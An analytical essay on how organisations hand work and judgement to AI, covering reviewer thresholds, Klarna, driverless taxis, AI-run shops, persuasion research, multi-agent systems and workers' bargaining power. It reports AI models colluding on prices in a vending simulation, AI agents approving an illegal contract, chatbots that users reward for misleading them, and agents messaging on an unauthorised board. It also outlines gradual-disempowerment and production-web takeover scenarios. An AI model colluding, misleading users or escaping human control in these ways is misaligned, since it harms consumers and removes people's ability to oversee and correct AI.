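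If the insurer's reviewer caught only 20% of bad drafts, her $10 check would be worth paying for only when more than 10% of drafts were bad. So the worse reviewers are at catching errors, the less reliable an AI has to be before it makes financial sense to stop using them. The insurer may not know how few errors she catches, because it never sees the ones she misses. It could find out by slipping deliberate errors into her pile, as airports do when they show screeners fake images of weapons.

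A firm may also have reasons to keep such a check, since a signature can satisfy a regulator and gives the firm somebody to blame. From outside, the firm appears to have kept control of its AI, and counting the decisions a person approves would support that impression.

Numbers from laboratory experiments are probably inaccurate for ordinary offices. Participants know they are being studied, which might make them more careful. Also, about a quarter of the AI's mammogram suggestions were wrong, and staying alert is presumably harder when the AI is wrong only once a week.

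### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that gave work to AI and then partly reversed the decision. It launched a customer-service chatbot in early 2024. According to Klarna figures published by OpenAI, which supplied the model, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. It did the work of 700 full-time agents, and customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected to gain $40 million from it.

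In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality, as quoted in VICE's *This Company Replaced Workers With AI. Now They’re Looking for Humans Again*. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. The chatbot now handles routine questions and people handle the complicated ones. An average satisfaction score across 2.3 million mostly simple conversations can easily hide poor results on the few difficult ones.

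The reversal was smaller than many headlines implied. Klarna had given too much work to AI and returned a little of it to people. The new hiring began with two people, and Siemiatkowski still expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, according to CNews' *Разворот на 180. Первая ИТ-компания разочаровалась в нейросетях* (2025). By February 2026, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 800 agents and expected to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, mostly by not replacing people who leave (Fortune, 2026).

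Klarna had good reason to notice its mistake, because annoyed customers can go to a competitor. Commonwealth Bank of Australia noticed even faster. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts in customer support because of a new AI system, then withdrew them in August after calls rose instead of falling, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ-бумеранг* (2026). In a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% said their organisation had cut a job because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. Of those, 38% said the AI had needed more human oversight than expected. A staffing firm benefits from rehiring, but the result suggests that employers often stop checking AI's work too early, even by their own standards.

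### Driverless taxis

A taxi's mistake can kill somebody, so one would expect a much stricter threshold for driverless taxis. In October 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened a taxi service near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Later that month it published its record in the area, which covered 6.1 million miles of automated driving, nearly all with a trained safety driver ready to take over. The cars had been in 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo's simulations suggested another 29 would have happened if the safety drivers had not intervened. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause life-threatening injuries.

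By these figures, the safety drivers prevented about one contact every 210,000 miles. If a driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 20 miles an hour (both numbers are guesses), the human check cost roughly $315,000 for each contact prevented. That is far more than the cost of a dented bumper and far less than the cost of a death. But 6.1 million miles is too few to tell how often the cars would kill somebody, since there is only a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads. Waymo had to use less serious outcomes to judge the risk of deaths. Over tens of millions of later miles without drivers, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than its researchers estimate for human drivers in the same places.

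A safety driver doesn't always prevent accidents either. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Regulators can also stop a company from removing the driver. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. Even Waymo still has remote staff who can advise its cars when they get stuck.

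### Why there is no single threshold

Rabanser and colleagues mention that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The insurer in the example stops checking once only one claim in forty is bad. No single level of reliability could describe both cases, even with a better benchmark.

At the software company, the limit depended mainly on how much time reviewers had and how easily programmers could undo a bad change. At Klarna, it depended on how many customers had unusual problems and whether they would put up with a chatbot. For taxis, the state decides whether a car may drive without a person, and the company then weighs the cost of a driver against the cost of crashes and the chance of losing its permit.

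Organizations are likely to demand the least reliability from AI before they stop checking its work where the people harmed by its mistakes can neither leave nor complain effectively. A benefits office may even save money by wrongly rejecting an application, unless the applicant appeals. If appeals are slow and few people file them, the office could stop checking an AI that makes more mistakes than any airline or taxi company would accept.

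## Handing judgement to AI

Delegating judgement to AI means letting it choose what to do, as well as having it do the work. A benefits office that stops checking its AI's rejections has delegated work, but it has still written the rules itself. If it asks the AI which rules would work best, or what the benefit should achieve, it delegates judgement too.

An insurer can find out within days whether AI processes claims correctly. But a company that enters a new market may need five years to learn whether that was wise, and it never sees what would have happened if it had stayed out. People may also disagree about what counts as success, since stricter rules for a benefit save money but leave some families worse off. And people who ask for advice usually don't know enough to tell good advice from advice that merely sounds good.

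Suppose a manager's big decisions turn out well 60% of the time, and an AI's would turn out well 70% of the time.

- After ten decisions each, the AI has the better record in only about 60% of cases. In the other 40%, the two are level or the manager looks better.
- To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the firm would need about 350 decisions from each.

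An insurer might handle 350 claims in a day, but a firm that makes four big decisions a year would need almost 90 years to make that many. If the manager were instead better by the same margin, there would still be a 40% chance that the AI looked at least as good after ten decisions. A firm could therefore trust AI before its judgement is better than a person's, or distrust it long afterwards.

Psychologists have found some evidence of unjustified distrust. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Unlike a chatbot, though, the model couldn't argue for its forecasts.

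### AI as a manager

Running a small shop is one of the easier tests of business judgement, because the owner sees a profit or loss within weeks. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run one in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked it.

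The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soda that cost $15 online, the AI only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers worked there. After one of them pointed this out, the AI said it would end discount codes, but it started offering them again within days.

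Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and new instructions, in which loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required the AI to research both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. People wrote that procedure, so some of the improvement came from their judgement. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

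Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a boss, a second AI titled chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss approved roughly eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused, and the number of refunds tripled. The boss ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, until a staff member stepped in. When Wall Street Journal reporters ran a similar shop with $1,000 to start, the AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

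Andon Labs also tests models in simulation. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI, the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest between three models with machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models could email one another and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

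In the United States, real shopkeepers who agree on prices with competitors can go to prison. The score counts only money, so an owner who picked the model with the highest balance might get a manager that breaks the law for him. This is a very small example of Christiano's worry about measurable targets. A vending machine is also an easy case, because everyone at least agrees that it should make money.

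In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, with a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that an AI agent called Luna hires the staff, picks the stock, sets the prices and deals with suppliers, while people serve the customers. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) calls Luna in effect the shop's chief executive, though people decided that there should be a shop. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that Luna could do all the separate tasks but that making a profit might take something more strategic.

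Research is harder to judge than retail. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising the work. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings, and they may share blind spots with the models they rated, like the shopkeeper and its boss. The figure also doesn't measure how good Claude's decisions were or show that Claude chooses what Anthropic researches. If it is roughly right, though, Anthropic handed over a lot of day-to-day direction within six months, which is far too soon to know whether Claude directed the research better than people would have.

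### AI in government

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand over judgement for three reasons. Rival states may gain an advantage by doing so first. AI can also work around the clock, put a new regulation into effect almost at once and apply it more consistently than thousands of officials. Finally, governments would have more control over AI that works as its operators intend than over officials, who may take bribes, build up a following or refuse orders they consider wrong.

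A government could count the last of these as an improvement, but citizens might not. Laws leave much to the discretion of the people who apply them. A caseworker can see that a rule makes no sense for the family in front of her, and a parliamentary committee can call her in and ask why she ignored it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI's decisions will be too complex for people to question in this way, so any review will have to rely on more AI. If AI also drafts the laws, they could become so complicated that people need AI to tell them what the law is.

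This is theory, and the publicly known uses of AI in government are more modest. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches. Albania went further, at least on paper, in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts. Such an announcement is better evidence of what a government wants voters to believe about AI than of who makes its decisions.

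The clearest case comes from Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. In 2023 a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged to the other 35 council members without telling them where it came from, and they passed it unanimously. By his account, ChatGPT had added provisions he hadn't thought of, including a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter. A chatbot far weaker than today's therefore made a small amount of policy.

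The AI only had to write an ordinance that 36 council members were willing to vote for. Nobody showed that it was better than one a municipal lawyer would have written, and that would be difficult to show, because a resident whose meter disappears will like the deadline for replacing it, but the city has to pay to meet it. Rosário chose the goal himself, and the council could have rejected the text or repealed it later. But his colleagues didn't know an AI had written it, so they had no particular reason to look harder at what the AI had added.

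### Personal decisions

Kulveit and colleagues expect emotional support, mentoring and therapy from AI to spread before they match the best human work, as AI stories and pictures did. Few people can get unlimited patience from others, but AI can supply it at any hour, so they may turn to it even if a good friend or therapist would do better. A woman wondering at two in the morning whether to leave her husband may have nobody else to ask, in which case the AI only has to seem better than no advice.

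*Who's in Charge?* measured how often such conversations could lead people astray. Its researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, had Claude models examine 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three risks:

- *Reality distortion*: the AI confirms or encourages false beliefs, such as that the user's family is conspiring against him.
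- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, such as whether her boyfriend is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user lets the AI make or carry out decisions that depend on her values, for instance by sending a break-up message it wrote.

The study didn't count asking for advice as a problem in itself. It also wouldn't count losing a skill such as navigating by the stars if satellite navigation takes people where they want to go.

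Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. The risk depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

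These rates describe what could have happened to users. The study found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because a user who later regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. The classifications are also uncertain. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every case that wasn't severe.

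In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. Approval fell below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values, often because they already regretted it, but stayed above average when they had come to believe something false. A company that used these ratings to improve its chatbot could therefore reward it for misleading people. In a further test, a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer did little to encourage or discourage risky ones.

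The share of rated conversations with such risks also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear from the study, because the people leaving ratings may have changed over that period. A high rating doesn't prove that users wanted to be misled, because they didn't see a better answer to compare with the one they got.

### Persuasion without better judgement

An AI adviser can also change what people want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Volunteers in Britain rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to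 £1,000.

Compared with a chat about something else, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and AI moved it by 12.9. About eight hours of coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. During the coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

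AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Volunteers were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false.

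So an AI can become more convincing without giving better advice. For example, writing faster can make it more persuasive about immigration or taxes without improving its judgement on either. This adds to automation bias in making it easier for people to trust AI too early.

These conversations lasted about 14 minutes, with strangers whom researchers had paid to take part, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. Five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. However, people who consult a chatbot every day hear from it again long before the effect of one conversation has faded. Nobody has yet run an experiment like this on years of daily advice.

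### One decision about a forest

Bad advice from AI is a reason to build better AI, which might deserve people's trust. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, complains in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that Kulveit and colleagues seem to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He writes that people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could be much better in all these ways. Keeping decisions from such AI might therefore be a grave mistake, and handing them over could increase people's effective control over what happens. Davidson accepts that "well-aligned" must mean that AI tells people the truth and represents their interests, not only that it doesn't try to kill everyone.

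A possible reply, based on Kulveit and colleagues' idea of implicit alignment, is that institutions may stop responding to people they no longer need, even if each decision the institutions make is good.

*Who's in Charge?* gives an example that can be used to test both positions. A resident must decide whether to support a project that would clear a forest. Suppose the project is 400 new homes and the town council makes the final decision. The councillors meet in the evenings and haven't read the 900-page file, and one of them has a brother in the building trade. An AI reads the whole file. It also learns from every resident's own AI assistant what that resident cares about, an arrangement similar to one Davidson suggests. It then finds room for the homes on a disused railway yard, so the forest stays.

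At a public meeting, perhaps 60 of the town's 40,000 residents would have spoken. The AI took account of all 40,000 and came up with something most of them prefer. Davidson seems to be right about this decision, and it is hard to say what the residents have lost.

Suppose that twenty years later the AI recommends clearing another forest, and 70% of residents object. If the council can still reject the recommendation and work out an alternative, the AI has been an excellent adviser. But by then the council may have let its planners go, because it hadn't needed them for years. Residents can vote the councillors out, but the new ones would have to ask the same AI. Even if the AI is right that the town needs the homes more than the trees, the residents would have lost the ability to insist on a different answer, and they would only find this out when they disagreed.

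Davidson would probably answer that truthful assistants would have warned the residents long before, and that the residents could have used their votes and money to keep a few planners. That is a good answer if people have such assistants and can follow their advice without losing out to competitors. But a neighbouring town might let its AI approve projects in a day without asking anybody, and win the investment. Davidson suspects that such pressures are weaker than aligned AI, human wealth and formal power combined, and that the few governments and companies controlling leading AI could agree on limits. He asks for concrete examples of incentives strong enough to prove him wrong, and Kulveit and colleagues offer few.

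Davidson also argues the other side. He imagines that customers would rather not hear that people are losing influence, so most companies sell them AI that plays it down. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* support this a little, since users approved more often of the conversations that risked misleading them. But those users were rating chats about their own lives, and voters might be more careful with a tool that governs their town.

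The hopeful version of the story, Davidson's, also requires much better AI than the worrying one. In his version, the AI must judge better than the council and represent the residents faithfully. But the council could replace its planners with a much worse system, as long as the system's recommendations look about as good to busy councillors as the planners' do. With two or three large planning decisions a year, the council could use either system for decades before it could tell from the results which one it had.

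## What many AI systems can do together

In the planning example, "the AI" that spared the forest was a collection of systems, including every resident's personal assistant. Any one assistant would probably do badly on a test of town planning, but the council relies on what all the systems can do together.

Most AI at work also gets some of its ability from the tools and procedures around it. A language model that gets long sums wrong can run a calculator program instead, and Anthropic's AI shopkeeper lost less money once it had better tools and a procedure for quoting prices. A firm deciding whether it still needs its staff will consider what models, tools, data and procedures can do together, so this combined ability is what matters for gradual disempowerment. Karnofsky's argument from numbers began with copies that could each do any remote job, but systems that can each do much less might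 still have a similar ability when combined.

### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that this general ability may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI.

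In one example, four AI agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A runs the project and has Agent B search for market news and company filings, and Agent C extract figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures, and Agent A summarizes the results.

The example only partly supports the hypothesis, because somebody already knew which four skills a financial report requires. A general network would have to work this out for unfamiliar tasks and then find agents with the right skills. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could look one another up in directories, split a task until each piece matches an agent's skills, or buy the skills they lack. General ability could develop slowly in this way, or suddenly when someone adds a better coordinator to existing agents.

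A network of AI systems might come before a single general system because of price. The strongest models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, as the appliance maker did for its manual. This creates a market for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one.

But the agents also have to be cheap to connect. If linking two of them takes an engineer a week, a firm will do it only for work it repeats many times. Shared standards reduce this cost. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced, connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents from different suppliers exchange tasks. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive and grow very quickly if it becomes nearly free.

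Nobody may notice when a patchwork becomes general, since there is no single system to test. The paper proposes watching for several signs:

- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a broad enough range of mental work.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can do keep getting harder, and new combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Some agents settle into stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information.

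The last sign means little by itself, because a busy cluster might only be processing invoices. The first sign is the most convincing, but checking it requires testing every member alone as well as the group, and the members may belong to dozens of firms. A regulator that tests models one at a time could approve all of them without learning what they can do together.

A patchwork could also include people. If a network of agents sets the goals and coordinates the work, but pays a person to inspect a building or answer a specialist question, Tomašev and colleagues still count it as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Because the work depends on her task, that person might be well paid if few others can do it, but she would have no say in what the work is for.

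*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a precursor to this idea called Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler thinks of AI as a collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than as a mind. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. The collection becomes general because it can produce a new service whenever somebody asks for one. Even a superhuman translator with deep knowledge of history and chemistry would have no reason to do anything except translate the text it is given.

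Drexler found this fairly reassuring. He expected competition to push firms and armies to hand AI their tactical decisions, where speed matters, but not their strategic ones. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and people can evaluate the AI's advice before acting on it. The planning example seems to weaken that last point, because the council could go decades without learning whether its AI gave good advice.

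### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a much darker story about the same kind of collection. Competing companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

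Its parts must be able to do the following:

- *Management software* must understand a company's cash flow, workflows and staff well enough to improve its decisions, and later to direct the staff and settle their conflicts.
- *Engineering software* must write programs, including better versions of the management software.
- *Negotiating software* must make deals faster than people can.
- *Robotic factories* must make almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers.
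- *Payment systems* must keep up with all this trade, either through digital currencies or through banks that are themselves automated.

None of these systems has to plan a takeover or be superintelligent, and most could come from separate suppliers. But together they cover most of an economy, including its physical work, so this scenario requires AI that can do a much wider range of jobs than translation or clerical work.

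For years, people benefit greatly from the web of companies. It sells them goods at very low prices, so they would struggle to prove in court that it harms them. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually stop producing for people, and end up using or destroying the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

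Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules either relax them or lose business to countries with looser ones. Each version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, fixing or closing one company would do little to change the web of companies.

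Companies have owners, and an AI that does what a firm's shareholders want shouldn't keep building factories while those shareholders run out of water. Critch writes that the firms' real objectives are opaque products of their training, which sounds like ordinary misaligned AI in every firm. Many systems would each be slightly wrong in the same direction, without any of them intending the outcome.

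The web might drift even with well-behaved AI, if boards gave up control to compete. Suppose each board meets its AI every week to approve large deals. A rival that skips the meeting can close those deals the same day. The other boards might then tell their AI to stop asking for approval, although they would all prefer that every board kept the meeting. How far this goes depends on how much profit a firm loses by holding the meeting. A firm could easily keep the meeting if it lost 1% of its profit, but not if it lost every deal. Critch doesn't estimate the loss, and it would be small if Drexler is right that speed matters little in strategy.

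Both stories also assume that AI systems will work together without people arranging every contact, and there is some evidence that they can. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, running separately, exchanged over 70,000 messages on a board that nobody had authorised.

### When copies make the same mistakes

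Letting agents interact doesn't guarantee better work. The simplest way to combine them is to ask several the same question and take a vote. For example, the insurer could ask several copies of a model, each right 80% of the time, whether each claim is valid.

If each copy were right 80% of the time and the copies made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But copies of one model tend to find the same claims difficult. For example, each copy might be right 96% of the time on the 75% of claims that are easy and 32% of the time on the 25% that are misleading, which still averages to 80%.

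| Copies voting | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if all copies find the same claims misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 80% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 75% |

Five votes are no better than one, and 101 votes are worse, because a large majority is almost certain to be wrong about the misleading claims. A standard statistical formula, which Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, apply to AI, shows how little the extra copies add:

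effective number of copies = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the actual number of copies. The correlation ρ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In the insurer's case, ρ is 0.48, so 101 copies provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested teams of up to 30 copies of 13 fairly small models. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time. At least one of 30 copies was right 54% of the time, but having the copies vote produced almost none of that gain. Averaging did little better on rough numerical estimates, because copies tended to be wrong in the same direction. Letting the copies see one another's answers and try again nearly doubled accuracy on the school problems. One partner helped as much as 29, so the benefit probably came mostly from trying again.

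Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how well they can check each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found in 2025 that errors were more similar between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. A second opinion may therefore become less independent as AI improves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Including weaker models in the vote may explain some of that gap. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so correct models were sometimes outvoted.

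Voting can work well when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which taking a vote among several answers from one model raised its accuracy on school mathematics by 17.9 points. Wrong answers to a calculation can split the vote, so the correct answer may win with fairly few votes, whereas a judgement about whether a claim is valid has only one possible wrong answer. Most of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models had to answer before they reasoned, which may explain why they benefited so much less from voting.

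The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, points out that a shared mistake is also hard to spot because it looks like agreement. For example, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and the AI managing it were both ready to sign the illegal onion contract. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their votes. That helps if the examiner can recognise the mistake, but an examiner built on the same model may not.

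### When teams beat single agents

Agents can also divide the work between them, as in the financial report. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison so far of single agents and teams. It covers four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and software joined their results. In the second they had a coordinator, in the third they discussed the work among themselves, and in the fourth they did both. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total number of steps, so a team couldn't do better just by doing more work.

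The table shows a single agent's average success rate on each of the six tests, and how much better or worse the teams did relative to it.

| Type of task | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Programming | 52% | −15% to −2% |
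| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied greatly. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. One agent on a team could read about regulation while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to look at these sources in turn and didn't get far into any of them.

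In Minecraft, a single agent built a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its steps on messages about a job that didn't need dividing.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This suggests that better models will need teams less, at least for tasks of today's difficulty. But the study used only six tests, so the effect of a high single-agent score is hard to separate from the effect of the type of task. One kind of team still gained a little on office tasks, where single agents scored 63%. The study included no models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two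 of the tests used only 20 tasks each.

Teams also cost more to run. The paper estimates that they needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. As with repeated attempts, this matters much more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons left out the user, and concludes that anyone who proposes a team of agents to serve users should have to show that it is worth having.

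### What tests of single models miss

A single model's score is likely to understate what a firm can do with AI when the work divides naturally into parts that need different tools or information, or when good answers are easy to recognise. In the insurer's example, at least one of the five copies is right on about 96% of claims. A reliable test could pick out the right answer where voting can't, raising the system's accuracy from 80% to about 96%. Programmers often have such tests, and so do mathematicians who can check a proof by computer. An insurer may have one for some claims, such as a record that shows whether a flight was cancelled.

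The score can overstate how well a system will perform when each step depends on the one before. Tests such as GDPval give the model all the background it needs, but in a firm another agent may have to supply it. Errors also compound, as they did in the building firm's bid, and handovers add new ones. If each of the four agents working on the financial report does its part well 95% of the time, they produce a good report 81% of the time. If each of the three handovers also has a 5% chance of losing something essential, they produce a good report only 70% of the time.

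Clerical and analytical work can often be split into parts and is fairly easy to check, so AI may be able to replace people there sooner than tests of single models suggest. Using more copies improves judgement much less. If the council asked five copies of its AI about the second forest and all five recommended clearing it, the councillors might take that for a consensus of experts, although they would have learned little more than from asking one.

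## Whether robots are needed

In the planning example, AI could choose the site and draw up the plans, but people would still have to build the 400 homes. Could people lose control while they still do most of the world's physical work?

One argument is that humans could lose control to AI even without robots. Whoever decides what gets built, who gets paid and what people read controls an organisation, and all of that is information work. AI can hire people to do the physical work, since a bricklayer can take orders from an AI as easily as from a human boss.

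The opposing argument is that people are safe until robots can replace them. It starts from implicit alignment. If institutions serve people because they need people's work, physical work like bricklaying counts as much as cognitive work like accountancy. People whose labour is indispensable can strike, refuse particular orders or bargain over them, so an economy that can't run without them must go on serving them, however much of the thinking AI does.

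### A port and a power grid

Software could run a port by assigning ships to berths, deciding where each container goes, setting prices and paying the staff, while 800 workers drive cranes, secure containers and repair machinery. If those workers walked out together, nothing would move. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of 62% over six years. They also used their leverage to keep contract terms that bar full automation.

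That leverage depends on how quickly the port can replace them. Suppose it loses $1 million for every day it is closed.

- If newcomers need 180 days of training, waiting for them costs $180 million. The port would pay up to $225,000 per worker to end the strike.
- If an AI can direct newcomers through cameras and earpieces after five days of training, waiting costs $5 million, or $6,250 per worker.

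Even without robots, AI could take away most of the bargaining power of people who do physical work, as long as enough other people want their jobs. Office workers probably would if AI had already taken theirs. Replacements can defeat even a strike by highly skilled workers. In 1981 the US government fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept much of the country's air traffic moving with supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike.

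A strike by a power grid's repair crews would take longer to have an effect, because the lines stay up until a storm brings them down. It would also hurt households, including the crews' own. But a crew that knows the right substation can cut off a data centre by hand, which gives these workers an unusual advantage over an AI.

The workers in both cases can stop the system, but they can't easily change how it runs. If the port's human planners left years ago, the dockers can shut the port down but may not be able to run it differently for even a week, because nobody knows which of 30,000 containers holds the insulin. A strike works well for a demand that management can simply grant, such as higher pay, but it is a clumsy way to influence the thousands of small decisions the software makes every day.

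### Indispensable workers without power

Being indispensable has also not always protected workers. In 1860 nearly four million enslaved people in the American South produced most of its cotton, the country's largest export. Slaveholders couldn't have done without them, yet enslaved people had no wages, no vote and no right to leave.

Scarce labour can leave workers worse off. After the Black Death, English peasants used the shortage of workers to win higher wages, and serfdom slowly died out. In Russia, where land was plentiful and workers were scarce, landowners got the state to tie peasants to the land. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour gives landowners a reason to take away workers' freedom, and that whether they succeed depends on politics.

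South Africa's gold mines relied on Black miners who couldn't vote, and police crushed the miners' strike in 1946. After the government began to recognise Black unions in 1979, strikes helped end white rule. The mines had needed these workers all along, but now the workers could organise better and were harder to suppress.

AI might read workers' messages and identify the organisers of a strike before it begins. But controlling workers also takes physical force, and slavery and serfdom relied on overseers, patrols and police. Without robots, an AI-run state would still need human police officers, who might refuse to fire on strikers. Armed drones could replace those officers, so a few thousand of them could weaken workers more than a million warehouse robots would.

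### Self-sufficient AI

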